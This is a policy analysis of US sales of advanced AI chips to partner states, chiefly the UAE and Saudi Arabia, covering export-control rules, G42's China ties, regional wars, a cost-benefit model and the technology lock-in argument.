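# Selling Advanced AI Chips to Partner States with Diverging Interests: Security Risks and Strategic Benefits

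## What is being sold, to whom, and under what rules

Exports of advanced AI chips to partner states are a disputed part of United States trade and security policy. A partner state is a country that receives the chips by agreement with the exporter and is neither the exporter's treaty ally nor its embargoed rival. Since May 2025, the United States has agreed to supply large numbers of these chips to partner states, mainly the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia.

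Supporters argue that the sales bring investment to the United States and tie buyers to American technology. Critics respond that the chips or their computing power may reach China, that the sales may strengthen governments whose interests differ from those of the United States, and that they place important infrastructure under foreign control or within range of attack.

The goods are advanced AI chips, and the servers built from them, used to train and run large AI models. US law controls them based on their performance. Figures in the debate range from a few tens of thousands of chips to well over a million, mostly because some refer to plans and others to permits or working machines.

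### Chips, clusters and gigawatts

A large AI model consists of billions of numbers, called weights. Developers train it by repeatedly running data through it, measuring the error and adjusting the weights slightly. Nearly all of this work is multiplying large tables of numbers, and most of the multiplications can run at the same time. A graphics processing unit (GPU), first designed for video games, can do thousands of these operations at once, while an ordinary processor does only a few. In this debate, "AI chip" nearly always means a GPU made for data centers.

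Training an advanced AI model takes far more than a hundred chips. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023, performs roughly 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers. At that rate, a single H100 would need more than 3,000 years to complete a training run of 10^26 operations. A hundred thousand H100s would need about twelve days at full speed, or about a month at a more realistic 40 percent of full speed. The chips lose time waiting because they share one model, and each needs results from the others before the next adjustment. The network between them therefore matters almost as much as the chips. Running a finished model for users needs less coordination, but with enough users it can take as much hardware as training.

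A server is a computer that contains several GPUs, ordinary processors, memory and network connections. Servers in the H100 generation usually held eight GPUs. Nvidia sells much of its later Blackwell generation in racks of 72 GPUs that work as one machine. A cluster is a large group of servers connected by a network fast enough for them to share one computation. The data center is the building that houses the servers, including its power supply and cooling.

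Companies usually state the size of a data center in watts because power limits how many chips it can hold. One gigawatt (GW), or 1,000 megawatts (MW), is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Hancock (2026) reported in *Gulf's AI Ambitions at Risk* that a recent Saudi project pairs about 27,000 GPUs with up to 84 MW, or about 3 kilowatts per GPU. At that rate, a one-gigawatt data center would hold roughly 320,000 GPUs.

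Counting chips is misleading when they come from different generations, so analysts often convert them into H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's computing rate by that of the H100. The GPU in Nvidia's GB300 systems, the product at the center of the Gulf deals, does 16-bit arithmetic about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, so it counts as about 2.5. The conversion is crude because it ignores differences in memory. Nvidia's H200 counts as one H100-equivalent because its arithmetic is no faster, but its larger and faster memory makes it better for many tasks. Newer GPUs also have circuits for 4-bit arithmetic, which the H100 lacks, and a comparison of 4-bit performance would favor them by much more than 2.5 to 1.

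### How export control works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Department of Commerce, administers the Export Administration Regulations, which cover goods with both civilian and military uses. BIS can attach conditions to an export license, which is government permission for a particular export. The regulations also cover chips that foreign factories make with American equipment, as CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, explains in its guide to the 2023 controls. Without this provision, the regulations would not cover most of the trade, because Nvidia has its chips made in Taiwan.

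BIS identifies the chips by performance. Its main measure, total processing performance (TPP), is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers involved. If a chip works at several bit lengths, the highest result counts. The H100's TPP is about 990 × 16, or just under 16,000. A second measure, performance density, divides TPP by the area of the chip's logic circuits in square millimeters and indicates roughly how modern the chip is. Under the thresholds that CSET describes, a data-center chip falls into the strictest class if it has a TPP of at least 4,800, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. BIS added the density test after Nvidia designed chips for China that stayed just below the original limits. Combining the lower TPP threshold with a density requirement lets BIS control weaker chips that a buyer could use in greater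 numbers, without also covering old chips that are equally weak. BIS adds up the performance of chips on the same circuit board, so exporters cannot avoid the limits by combining several small ones.

In January 2026 BIS began allowing case-by-case licenses to sell China chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, and gave the H200 as an example. The Gulf states are buying GB300 systems, whose GPUs have a TPP of at least 40,000, well above what a Chinese buyer could obtain under that policy. This is one reason the chance of leakage from the Gulf matters.

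A license exception is a standing permission in the regulations that lets exporters make a class of shipments without applying for the license they would otherwise need, as long as they meet the exception's terms. BIS created one in 2023 for gaming chips and weaker data-center chips. By CSET's reading, it let a seller ship an Nvidia gaming card to a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Vietnam without a license, while shipping the same card to China required an expedited license.

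BIS sorts destination countries into groups. Groups A:5 and A:6 contain countries on friendly terms with the United States. Group D contains countries of concern, with a subgroup for each reason: D:1 for national security, D:2 for nuclear matters, D:3 for chemical and biological weapons, D:4 for missile technology and D:5 for a US arms embargo. China, Russia and Iran are in D:5. A country can be in several groups.

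License requirements also depend on where the recipient is headquartered. Since November 2023, sending the chips to a firm has required a license, wherever the firm receives them, if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) reaffirmed this rule after exporters asked whether it still applied. In CSET's examples from 2023, BIS would probably refuse a license to send H100s to an Alibaba subsidiary in Saudi Arabia, but would probably grant one for the Saudi subsidiary of the French cloud company OVHcloud.

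### From the 2023 controls to the rules now in force

The first chip controls, issued in October 2022, applied only to China and Macau. In October 2023 BIS extended them to 43 more countries, mostly in the Middle East, Africa and Central Asia. These included the UAE and Saudi Arabia, whose purchases of top chips then needed US approval. CSET attributes the extension to concerns that chips would reach China through third countries and that some of these countries had research ties with Chinese institutions. Saudi Arabia was one of the three countries in this group whose researchers most often co-authored AI papers with Chinese scientists.

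In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule, which would have required a license for top chips almost everywhere. The Trump administration announced on May 13, 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. Two days later, in Abu Dhabi, President Trump and the UAE's president announced plans for a joint AI campus. Trump's Gulf tour also produced agreements with Saudi Arabia. On November 19, 2025, the Commerce Department authorized the first large sales to Emirati and Saudi AI companies. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) places this authorization at the core of a wider "Compute Diplomacy".

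The diffusion rule's worldwide license requirement nevertheless remained in the regulations. According to *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, a Federal Register rule that took effect on July 10, 2026, BIS was then enforcing it only for destinations in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, except those also in A:5 or A:6, and for firms headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau, wherever those firms were located. The same rule moved the UAE out of D:3 and D:4 and into A:5, alongside countries such as Germany and Japan. That move alone would have ended the license requirement for chips going there, but BIS kept the requirement for the UAE by name and then exempted a list of approved entities: UAE government agencies, the Abu Dhabi AI company G42 and its affiliate Core42, and eight American companies with their subsidiaries.

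That position lasted four months, until an interim rule took effect on November 19, 2026. The rule keeps the license requirement for D:1, D:4 and D:5 and, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), extends it to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. BIS cited the risk of diversion, in which exported hardware goes to a user or place that the exporter did not authorize. Qualifying recipients headquartered in the United States are exempt in those five countries. The rule also covers data centers that rent significant computing power to companies from D:5 countries or Macau. BIS (2026) presented this part as aligning the rules for remote access, the use of computing power over a network, with those for physical shipments.

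The table below gives the result for five partner states. The group entries come from BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740*. The subgroups come from two older editions, the 2011 edition for the D groups and the 2021 edition for India.

| Country | Relevant groups | License for top AI chips since November 19, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | D:3, D:4 | Required |
| Kazakhstan | D:1, D:3 | Required |
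| UAE | A:5 | Required, except for approved entities |
| Malaysia | None in A:5, A:6 or D | Required, except for qualifying US-headquartered recipients |
| India | A:5 | Not required |

In every row, a recipient headquartered in China or another D:5 country still needs a license. India is the clearest example of a partner state that can otherwise buy without one, and Malaysia was another until November 2026.

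These differences come mostly from the D groups, country lists that Washington drew up to deal with missiles, chemical weapons and older security concerns. BIS applied them to chips in 2023. Saudi Arabia needs a license because it is on the missile-technology list. Malaysia was on no such list, so its data centers could install top chips without a license while Saudi ones waited for permits. The November rule is the first to require a license for Malaysia because of what might happen to the chips themselves.

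### What the two Gulf states have announced, licensed and received

The largest planned project is the campus in Abu Dhabi. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), it is planned to have 5 GW of data-center capacity on ten square miles, starting with 1 GW. G42, whose earlier ties to Chinese companies had troubled Washington, is building the campus and will operate it with American partners. The UAE hosts the campus, but the agreement reserves the computing power for American hyperscalers (very large cloud companies) and other approved cloud providers. The first gigawatt is Stargate UAE, a cluster of GB300s that G42 is developing with Nvidia and other US companies.

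At 3 kilowatts per GPU, the full campus would hold about 1.6 million chips. It could draw power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026). Its completion date therefore depends on power stations as well as export policy.

The best-known chip figure comes from Reuters, which cited unnamed sources rather than an official document. It reported in May 2025 that a preliminary agreement would let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, with a fifth for G42 and the rest for American companies building there. The figure is plausible as a plan, since about three years of such imports would fill the campus, but it does not show how many chips have been sold.

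Saudi Arabia's counterpart to G42 is Humain, a state-backed AI company. On the day of the November 2025 authorizations, Humain said it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips, and Elon Musk announced a 500 MW data center in the kingdom, a joint project of Humain and his company xAI. Humain's plans have since grown to more than 6 GW of capacity, according to the Saudi business newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah (2026). That would exceed the capacity of the whole Abu Dhabi campus.

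The authorizations were far smaller. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* reads, "Both companies are receiving approvals to purchase the equivalent of up to 35,000" GB300s. This could mean 35,000 between them, but *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* (Pietsch, 2025) reported 35,000 each, or 70,000 in all, which is the more natural reading. The unit is also slightly ambiguous. Nvidia uses the name GB300 for a module that joins one ordinary processor to two GPUs, so read literally, the figure would mean twice as many GPUs. The press has generally taken it to mean 35,000 chips.

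On that count, each company's allowance is nearly 90,000 H100-equivalents, which would need about 110 MW. That is a large enough cluster for serious training work, but it is only about a tenth the size of Stargate UAE and a third of what G42 alone was to receive each year under the reported agreement. Humain's allowance covers 6 percent of the chips it said it wanted.

License totals no longer indicate how much hardware may go to the UAE. The July 2026 rule names the approved entities and the kinds of hardware they may receive, but does not limit the quantity. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) lists G42, Core42, Amazon, Apple and xAI among the companies that no longer need licenses for chips and servers. These exemptions, which do not cover Humain, make the pace of the UAE build-out depend more on money, electricity and Nvidia's supply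 than on individual decisions by BIS.

Delivery lags well behind both plans and permits. *UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) reports that in December 2026 Khazna, G42's data-center company, finished two buildings for the Abu Dhabi campus's first 200 MW, which is 4 percent of the planned 5 GW. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reports that the site is now entering commissioning, the testing of power, cooling and equipment before normal operation. The completion of a building does not show how many chips are installed in it.

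The layout of the rest is unsettled. *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that after Iran's attacks on the Gulf in March 2026, planners began to redraw the single campus as a network of smaller sites across the country. Reuters's six unnamed sources left open whether anyone had approved the new plan and how it would affect cost and schedule. The 5 GW figure is therefore best read as a target for the whole country, and it may no longer apply to a single site.

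Evertiq's *AMD Instinct AI infrastructure goes live in Saudi Arabia* (2026) reports that systems with MI355X GPUs from AMD, an American rival of Nvidia, are already serving Humain's customers in Saudi Arabia. AMD, Cisco and Humain plan to add up to 250 MW from 2027 and aim for 1 GW by 2030. The 27,000 Nvidia GPUs announced in October 2026 are to arrive in phases from the last quarter of that year, with large deployments only from mid-2027. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reports that 50 MW of the 84 MW in the Nvidia plan is for an American customer that the companies have not named. More than half of the new capacity would then serve a foreign user, so the number of chips in a host state can greatly overstate the number available for its own use.

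Humain's borrowing shows the same gap between planned capacity and the chips being financed. According to *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026), a post on Nexithon Technologies' company blog, a Saudi state fund agreed on November 8, 2026, to lend Humain up to $293 million for GPUs that would use about 25 MW. The fund also agreed to lend up to $373 million for substations and power lines that could eventually supply 1 GW, 40 times as much power.

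## What it means for interests to be partly aligned

The governments that buy advanced AI chips share some aims with the United States and reject others. Two states have partly aligned interests when their aims agree on some issues and conflict on others that the chips could affect. This last condition excludes most disagreements between governments. For example, more AI chips in the UAE would hardly change the outcome of a dispute with the United States over oil production. They would matter a great deal in a dispute over whether Chinese companies may rent advanced computing power, because a data center in Abu Dhabi could supply it.

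The exporter has to assess the host state's alignment separately on each issue, because a single score for friendliness would hide the differences between them. These issues are China's access to the hardware, the host state's own military and police uses, the protection of the models that run there, and the region's wars.

Alignment also changes over time. A chip is useful for perhaps five years, and the building and its power lines last for decades, so the buyer's aims matter throughout that time. The exporter's aims can change too. In January 2025 the Biden administration wanted to cap the number of advanced chips in the UAE. By May the Trump administration was promoting a giant data center campus there, although Emirati aims had hardly changed.

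### Alliance, neutrality and weak enforcement

An alliance is a commitment, usually in a treaty, to act together in defined circumstances. NATO members promise to treat an armed attack on one as an attack on all, but their interests can still differ on other matters. Turkey, a member since 1952, bought air-defense missiles from Russia, and in 2019 the United States removed it from the F-35 fighter program. A treaty discourages states from acting on such differences but does not remove them.

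A partly aligned state may fight beside the exporter in one war and arm a force the exporter opposes in another. This differs from neutrality, which is a policy of staying out of other states' conflicts, though a neutral state may trade with both sides.

A government with weak enforcement may sincerely want to keep chips out of China but lack the ability to do it, for example because it has too few inspectors. Weak enforcement can be distinguished from conflicting aims by asking whether the leaks would stop if the government could see and control everything on its territory. If they would, the problem is weak enforcement, and training, inspections or tracking devices could reduce it. Otherwise, the government is choosing to allow the leaks, and better customs equipment will not help.

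An ally whose relevant interests fully align with America's can still lose chips to smugglers if its customs controls are poor. Smugglers could set up shell companies there, order 10,000 chips and send 1,000 of them to China before anyone checks. The ally might then prosecute the smugglers, but the chips would already be gone.

Another state might care only about itself but depend on American protection. Suppose a rival offers it a reward worth 2 units for secret access to its chips, and American protection is worth 40 units to it. The state does better by refusing as long as it thinks there is more than a 5 percent chance that Washington will catch it and withdraw protection, since 5 percent of 40 is 2. It may behave exactly like the loyal ally for years. The definition still counts its interests as only partly aligned, because it agrees with Washington about its own defense but disagrees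 about the rival's access. Its interest in American protection keeps it from granting that access only while Washington can detect a breach and would punish it. If Washington comes to need the state's air bases, the threat to withdraw protection becomes less believable, and the state may change its conduct even though its aims are the same.

A partner's interests can also change because its government falls. Suppose a government's aims fully match the exporter's, but each year there is a 4 percent chance that a hostile government replaces it. The chance of replacement is about 18 percent over five years (1 − 0.96^5) and about 34 percent over ten. An assessment made on the day of the sale would miss this risk. Iran under the shah received 79 American F-14 fighters before the 1979 revolution, and the Islamic Republic flew them against Iraq in the 1980s. An exporter could stop supplying software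 updates and replacement parts for AI chips, but the installed chips would keep working for some time.

### G42's break with China

The UAE's interests conflict most clearly with those of the United States over China, and most of the evidence concerns G42. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is also the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, so G42 is hardly an ordinary private company. The Middle East Institute lists G42's partnerships with the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei and the genetics company BGI Genomics, a stake in TikTok's owner ByteDance, and a $10 billion fund with an office in Shanghai.

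Huawei, which is under US sanctions, had also supplied G42's technology infrastructure, according to Fortune's (2023) account of a New York Times investigation. Biden administration officials pressed G42 to break these ties. In December 2023, the company said it would replace its Chinese hardware suppliers with American ones. "We cannot work with both sides," its chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times (quoted in Fortune, 2023).

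Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024, after consulting the U.S. and UAE governments. Tarun Chhabra, a White House technology adviser, called the deal a "positive development" because it pushed Huawei out (Fortune, 2024). Under the agreement, G42 reportedly sold its holdings in Chinese companies and removed up to $2 billion of Chinese hardware from its data centers (Adamson, *The UAE's Trump-Era AI Strategy*, 2025).

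Removing the hardware was costly and bears directly on chip security, since equipment from a Chinese supplier could give that supplier access to the network. The sale of the holdings means less. Adamson cites a July 2024 Bloomberg report that G42's Chinese investments had secretly gone to Lunate, a new investment company that Sheikh Tahnoon also oversees. If so, Tahnoon, who controls G42, kept his influence over the shares even though G42 no longer owned them.

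The UAE as a whole did not break with China. Its government put non-oil trade with China at $82 billion in 2023, up 34 percent in two years, and in February 2025 a delegation of 140 senior officials visited China to discuss investment, including in new technologies. Adamson also quotes an Emirati assistant minister who said that countries caught between Washington and Beijing were "trying to learn from the UAE model". The remark supports the conclusion that the UAE wants to profit from both relationships for as long as it can, but not Adamson's stronger inference that officials may be preparing for a future in which the UAE sides with China. Because the UAE wants to keep both relationships, CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions* urges American officials to ask how Emirati technology companies other than G42 will separate from China.

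The most serious allegation is that G42 gave Huawei technology that China used to extend the range of its PL-15 and PL-17 air-to-air missiles. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that US agencies had obtained intelligence of this in 2022. According to Middle East Eye's *UAE firm provided technology for China to upgrade missiles*, the technology included software to optimize the missiles' flight. The newspaper's sources did not know whether G42 expected the Chinese military to use it, and the transfer may have been legal. The Week's *UAE allegedly gave China the key PL-15 missile tech* (2025) reports that G42 called the claims "false and defamatory". FDD's *New Tech Transfer Between UAE and China* (2025), which urges Washington to consider suspending technology transfers to the UAE, describes the report as unconfirmed.

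Accounts differ on whose technology it was. Senate Banking Democrats' *American National Security for Sale*, a partisan staff report, calls it US technology, while Middle East Eye calls it G42's. If it was American, G42 had already passed on something the United States had trusted it with. If it was G42's own, the episode shows how close the company was to Huawei, but G42 broke no promise to an American supplier. The intelligence dates from 2022, before G42 agreed to remove its Chinese hardware, so it cannot show that the later separation failed. It is mainly useful as evidence of what G42 did when Washington had set no clear penalty. The Week reports that Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, later told senior Emirati officials that it was "one strike and you're out".

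### The war in Sudan

Since April 2023, Sudan's army has been fighting the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group that has carried out mass killings in Darfur. Publicly, the UAE and the United States both want outside support for the warring parties to end. An American draft resolution at the United Nations demanded that all countries "cease any direct or indirect support to the warring parties", according to Africanews' *Transnational network fuelling war in Sudan, UN report claims* (2026). The UAE has called for an end to all outside military support and for an arms embargo on the whole of Sudan. It says it has supplied no weapons to either side, according to Ata's *UAE calls for immediate ceasefire and civilian-led process in Sudan* (2026).

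The evidence against that denial has grown. In October 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Pentagon and State Department intelligence agencies had seen an increase in Emirati weapons going to the RSF, including advanced Chinese-made drones (Middle East Eye, *UAE increasing support to Sudan's RSF with new Chinese drones*). In September 2026 a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that a network spanning several countries had supplied the RSF with weapons, training and foreign fighters. It estimated that up to 2,000 Colombian contractors had helped with drones and other advanced weapons (Le Poidevin, 2026, *Foreign support, drones fuel Sudan war and possible war crimes*).

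The mission attributed a significant role in the network to "individuals and entities" with links to the UAE, which could mean private companies. Human Rights Watch had already written in May 2026 about an Abu Dhabi security company, licensed to work for the government, that appeared to have hired Colombians who fought alongside the RSF. In December it accused the state itself, saying in a statement carried by allAfrica's *Sudan* (2026) that Emirati authorities trained Colombian fighters, gave them instructions, and at times instructed RSF fighters too. The evidence comes from interviews with seven Colombians and eleven former RSF officers. Ten of those officers had defected to the Sudanese army, which has a strong motive to blame the UAE, but some of the Colombians, who had no such motive, described the same training and instructions.

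Sudan matters to chip policy because it shows how the UAE responds to American objections, although none of these accounts involves AI chips or data centers. Vice President Kamala Harris objected to the arms shipments in December 2023. In May 2024, the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, raised American intelligence about them with Sheikh Tahnoon, his Emirati counterpart and the chairman of G42. Middle East Eye, citing the New York Times, reported that the complaints had little effect. According to Senate Banking Democrats, the State Department approved a $1.4 billion arms sale to the UAE in May 2025 over the objections of members of Congress who had cited the RSF.

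The UAE gave up Huawei equipment when its access to American chips depended on doing so. Little depended on the UAE's compliance in Sudan, and by most accounts its conduct there did not change. The self-interested state in the thought experiment would likely act the same way. This suggests that the UAE will keep promises about chips as long as it would lose more than it gained by breaking them.

### The war with Iran

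The best evidence of shared aims comes from the war that began on February 28, 2026, when the United States and Israel started bombing Iran. RUSI's *The U.A.E. Has Been Secretly Carrying Out Attacks on Iran* (2026) quotes the analyst H.A. Hellyer as saying that the UAE had not wanted the war. The Jerusalem Post reports that the Gulf states at first refused to let anyone use their bases or airspace for strikes on Iran, and that some changed their policy only after Iran attacked them. Iran fired more than 2,800 missiles and drones at the UAE, more than at any other country, including Israel.

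The UAE then carried out dozens of airstrikes on Iran in coordination with the United States and Israel, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by JNS's *UAE pounded Iran with dozens of airstrikes during war*. The targets included the port of Bandar Abbas, an oil refinery on Lavan Island and the Asaluyeh petrochemical complex. Israel sent Iron Dome air-defense batteries, with troops, to the UAE. Axios' *Israel sent "Iron Dome" system and troops to UAE during Iran war* (2026) quotes an Emirati official as saying that the war had been "a real eye-opening moment" about who the country's friends were.

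Even here, the partners' aims did not fully match. The joint strike on Asaluyeh caused such alarm about energy supplies that the United States pressed Israel to stop attacking Iranian energy sites, according to The Algemeiner's *UAE Carried Out Dozens of Airstrikes on Iran* (2026). The Emirati attacks continued through the day after the United States and Iran announced a ceasefire in early April. The UAE wanted to punish Iran for attacks on Emirati oil and gas, while the United States also had to consider world energy prices.

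When BIS eased export controls on the UAE in July 2026, one reason it gave was that the country had "played a key role advancing U.S. interests" in Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. The rule in the Federal Register also cites the UAE's status since 2024 as a Major Defense Partner, its investment in the United States and its own export control system. BIS thus gave separate reasons to trust the UAE's intentions and its ability to enforce rules, but the rule contains much more detail about the partnership than about how well Emirati controls work in practice.

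The war is a weaker explanation for the chip sales as a whole because the campus agreement came nine months before it and the Commerce Department authorized sales to G42 three months before it. Senate Banking Democrats offer another explanation. They point out that four days before President Trump's inauguration, a company associated with Sheikh Tahnoon agreed to pay half a billion dollars for 49 percent of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company. They also list ten later decisions that favored the UAE. The timing does not prove that the investment caused any of these decisions, and the White House has denied any conflict of interest, but it does raise the question of whose interests the UAE's are aligned with. A buyer may be on excellent terms with the officials who approve exports and still have aims that conflict with their country's.

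### Saudi Arabia, India and Malaysia

Unlike the UAE, Saudi Arabia declined to join the strikes in the Iran war. It favored diplomacy and complained to Washington that Emirati attacks could provoke Iranian retaliation against the region's energy facilities, according to The Algemeiner. By the standard that BIS applied to the UAE, this makes Saudi Arabia a less useful partner. But its worry about energy supplies was close to the one that led Washington to restrain Israel, so on that issue Saudi aims may have been closer than Emirati aims to American ones. On China, a former senior US official told Middle East Eye that "the Saudis might be a little better" than the UAE. That is one anonymous opinion, and Saudi scientists' frequent collaboration with Chinese colleagues on AI is evidence against it. Which of the two Gulf states ranks as the better-aligned partner would depend on which issue an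 exporter put first.

India's differences with the United States mostly concern matters that AI chips would not affect, such as its continued purchases of Russian oil after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022. India's own security gives it strong reasons to agree with Washington about China. India and China have a disputed border, and Pakistan says it shot down an Indian aircraft in 2025 with the PL-15, the Chinese missile that G42's technology allegedly improved. India became a major defense partner of the United States in 2016 and gained better trade terms. Emirati officials cited that precedent when they asked the White House for chips after the Iran war began, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war*.

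Malaysia is not an American ally, but like the ally with poor customs control, it raises more doubt about enforcement than about aims. It trades heavily with both the United States and China, and it takes no part in American wars. BIS cited the risk of diversion when it imposed a license requirement on Malaysia in November 2026. The exemption for qualifying companies with American headquarters suggests that BIS was worried mainly about who would hold the chips, since those companies operate under the same Malaysian government as everyone else.

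### Comparing export with refusal

An estimate of the buyer's aims is only one part of the decision. The exporter also needs to know what it would gain from the sale, what could go wrong for other reasons, and what would happen if it refused. A simple comparison puts these together. Exporting is worthwhile if

B − (p₁H₁ + p₂H₂ + … + pₙHₙ) > A − sC

The left side is the expected value of exporting, and the right side is the expected value of refusing. The terms are as follows:

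- B is the benefit of the export to the exporting country, including revenue, investment and influence. It includes only what would not happen without the export.
- H₁ to Hₙ are the sizes of the possible harms, such as diversion to a rival or the theft of model weights.
- p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities that the export leads to each harm during the hardware's useful life.
- A is what the exporting country gains by using the same chips elsewhere, for example by selling them to another customer.
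- s is the probability that a rival supplies the buyer with comparable hardware if the exporter refuses.
- C is the cost to the exporter if that happens, including lost influence and any harm the buyer could then do with the rival's hardware.

All values must be in the same unit. Nobody can measure influence and military risk precisely on one scale, but the comparison shows which estimates a conclusion depends on.

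In an example with invented numbers, an export brings a benefit of 10. It also carries a 10 percent chance of diversion (a loss of 20), a 20 percent chance that the host state misuses the chips (a loss of 10), and a 5 percent chance of theft or attack (a loss of 40). Each risk has an expected loss of 2, so exporting is worth 10 − 6 = 4. If the exporter refuses, it can sell the chips elsewhere for a gain of 5, but there is a 30 percent chance that a rival steps in (a loss of 10). Refusing is worth 5 − 3 = 2, so exporting is better.

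Exporting is only slightly better than refusing. If the chance of theft or attack is 10 percent instead of 5, exporting is worth only 2, the same as refusing. The two choices are also equal if the chance that a rival steps in is 10 percent instead of 30, because refusing is then worth 4. The chance that a rival steps in depends on how many good chips China can spare, not on how the buyer feels about the United States.

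The next table changes only the probabilities. The benefit, the size of each harm and the value of refusing stay the same, and all the numbers are again hypothetical.

| | Original buyer | Friendlier buyer, poor security | Less friendly buyer, good security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Expected cost of diversion | 10% × 20 = 2 | 10% × 20 = 2 | 5% × 20 = 1 |
| Expected cost of misuse by the host | 20% × 10 = 2 | 2% × 10 = 0.2 | 30% × 10 = 3 |
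| Expected cost of theft or attack | 5% × 40 = 2 | 20% × 40 = 8 | 2% × 40 = 0.8 |
| Value of exporting | 4 | −0.2 | 5.2 |
| Value of refusing | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Better choice | Export | Refuse | Export |

The friendlier buyer's good intentions almost eliminate deliberate misuse, but they do not protect the chips from theft or missile strikes. The less friendly buyer misuses the chips more often, but it is the better customer because it guards them well against these much larger losses. With other numbers the friendlier buyer would be the better customer, so an exporter cannot choose between them knowing only how friendly each one is.

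The calculation has limits. Adding up the harms double-counts any losses that overlap. For instance, a rival that has already stolen a model's weights gains less from a second route to the same model. The harms may also grow faster than the number of chips, so selling 35,000 could be worthwhile even if selling a million is not. The exporter can also attach conditions to the sale, which lower the probability of some harms but reduce the benefit somewhat.

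The UAE helped against Iran before the July 2026 rule, so that help is not a benefit of the rule. The rule would produce a benefit of this kind only if rewarding the UAE made it or other states more willing to help in future. The help is better evidence about the UAE's aims, since it suggests the UAE is less likely to knowingly help an enemy of the United States. But it is weaker evidence about China, which is the UAE's largest trading partner, than about Iran, which was firing missiles at Emirati cities and oil facilities.

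The war also provides little evidence about whether Emirati data centers are secure. According to The Jerusalem Post, Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, said that a good partner against Iran had not necessarily "demonstrated the capability to keep a data center secure". Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, has defended the rule as a gain for AI security (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*), but Core42 is one of the companies the rule favors.

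A government that sides openly with the United States may be less likely to misuse American chips, but close cooperation can also make an attack on those chips more likely. Iran's targets in the Gulf included American bases, according to Axios' *UAE considers striking Iranian missile sites as regional war spreads* (2026), and its attacks also reached data centers. The fighting paused in April, but in September Iran struck Bahrain, Kuwait, Jordan and Iraqi Kurdistan, as *UAE condemns Iran's 'hostile attacks' across region* (Vujanovic, 2026) reports.

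## The argument that exports bind partners to American technology

An exporter weighing a chip sale against a refusal can count influence over the buyer as one benefit of selling. Supporters of the sales expect this influence because the chips come with other American technology that is costly to leave. They call the layers an AI service needs, from chips and data centers through cloud software and models to applications, the AI technology stack. Lock-in means that a buyer stays with one supplier because switching would cost more than it gains.

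### The case for binding partners

Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said in July 2025 that he wanted "the entire world to be running on an American artificial intelligence stack", according to CSET's *U.S. AI Statecraft*. David Sacks, who helped negotiate the 2025 Gulf deals as President Trump's AI adviser, has measured success in the AI race by market share. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has argued that American technology should be the global standard for AI, which would help Nvidia sell chips.

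An example shows the argument at its strongest. Suppose a Gulf government buys 100,000 Nvidia chips. Its engineers learn Nvidia's software, an American company runs a cloud service on the chips, and ministries move their tax and health records into it. Five years later, a Chinese supplier offers a similar system for 20 percent less. The government declines because switching would take two years and disrupt its hospitals. It buys American chips again, which helps fund the next generation of chips, and it avoids actions that might lead Washington to stop deliveries. If the United States had refused the first sale and China had made it, the same difficulty of switching would protect the Chinese supplier.

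This is why advocates want to sell early. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *America has a plan to win the AI export race* argues that switching costs rise over time and that the governance assumptions in a system's first design tend to outlast the first contract. The America First Policy Institute's *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China* expects American standards to spread along with the technology.

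The argument has four premises:

- Buyers of American chips will also use American cloud services and models.
- Switching to another supplier later will be costly.
- The buyers' dependence gives the United States influence over them.
- A larger user base makes American technology stronger.

Some of these claims could be true without the others. For instance, a larger user base might strengthen Nvidia even if Washington gained no influence over the buyers.

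### What makes switching costly

Programmers write software for Nvidia's chips with CUDA, a platform released in 2007. The hardest parts to write are kernels, small programs that run on thousands of parts of a chip at once. A fast kernel is tuned to the chip's memory sizes and the order in which the chip fetches data, so a kernel for an Nvidia chip may run slowly on another company's chip or not at all. Nvidia also supplies libraries of finished kernels for common operations and for communication between chips. A buyer that leaves Nvidia has to replace all of this software and test the replacements.

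Most AI developers use PyTorch, a free programming framework that selects kernels for them, and never write their own. PyTorch also works with AMD's chips, so a common model may need little work to run on them. Training is harder to move because it depends on fast communication among thousands of chips, and a small numerical error can spoil weeks of work. Staff who have spent years finding faults in Nvidia clusters also need time to learn how another company's machines fail. Switching should become easier as AI systems get better at writing and testing code.

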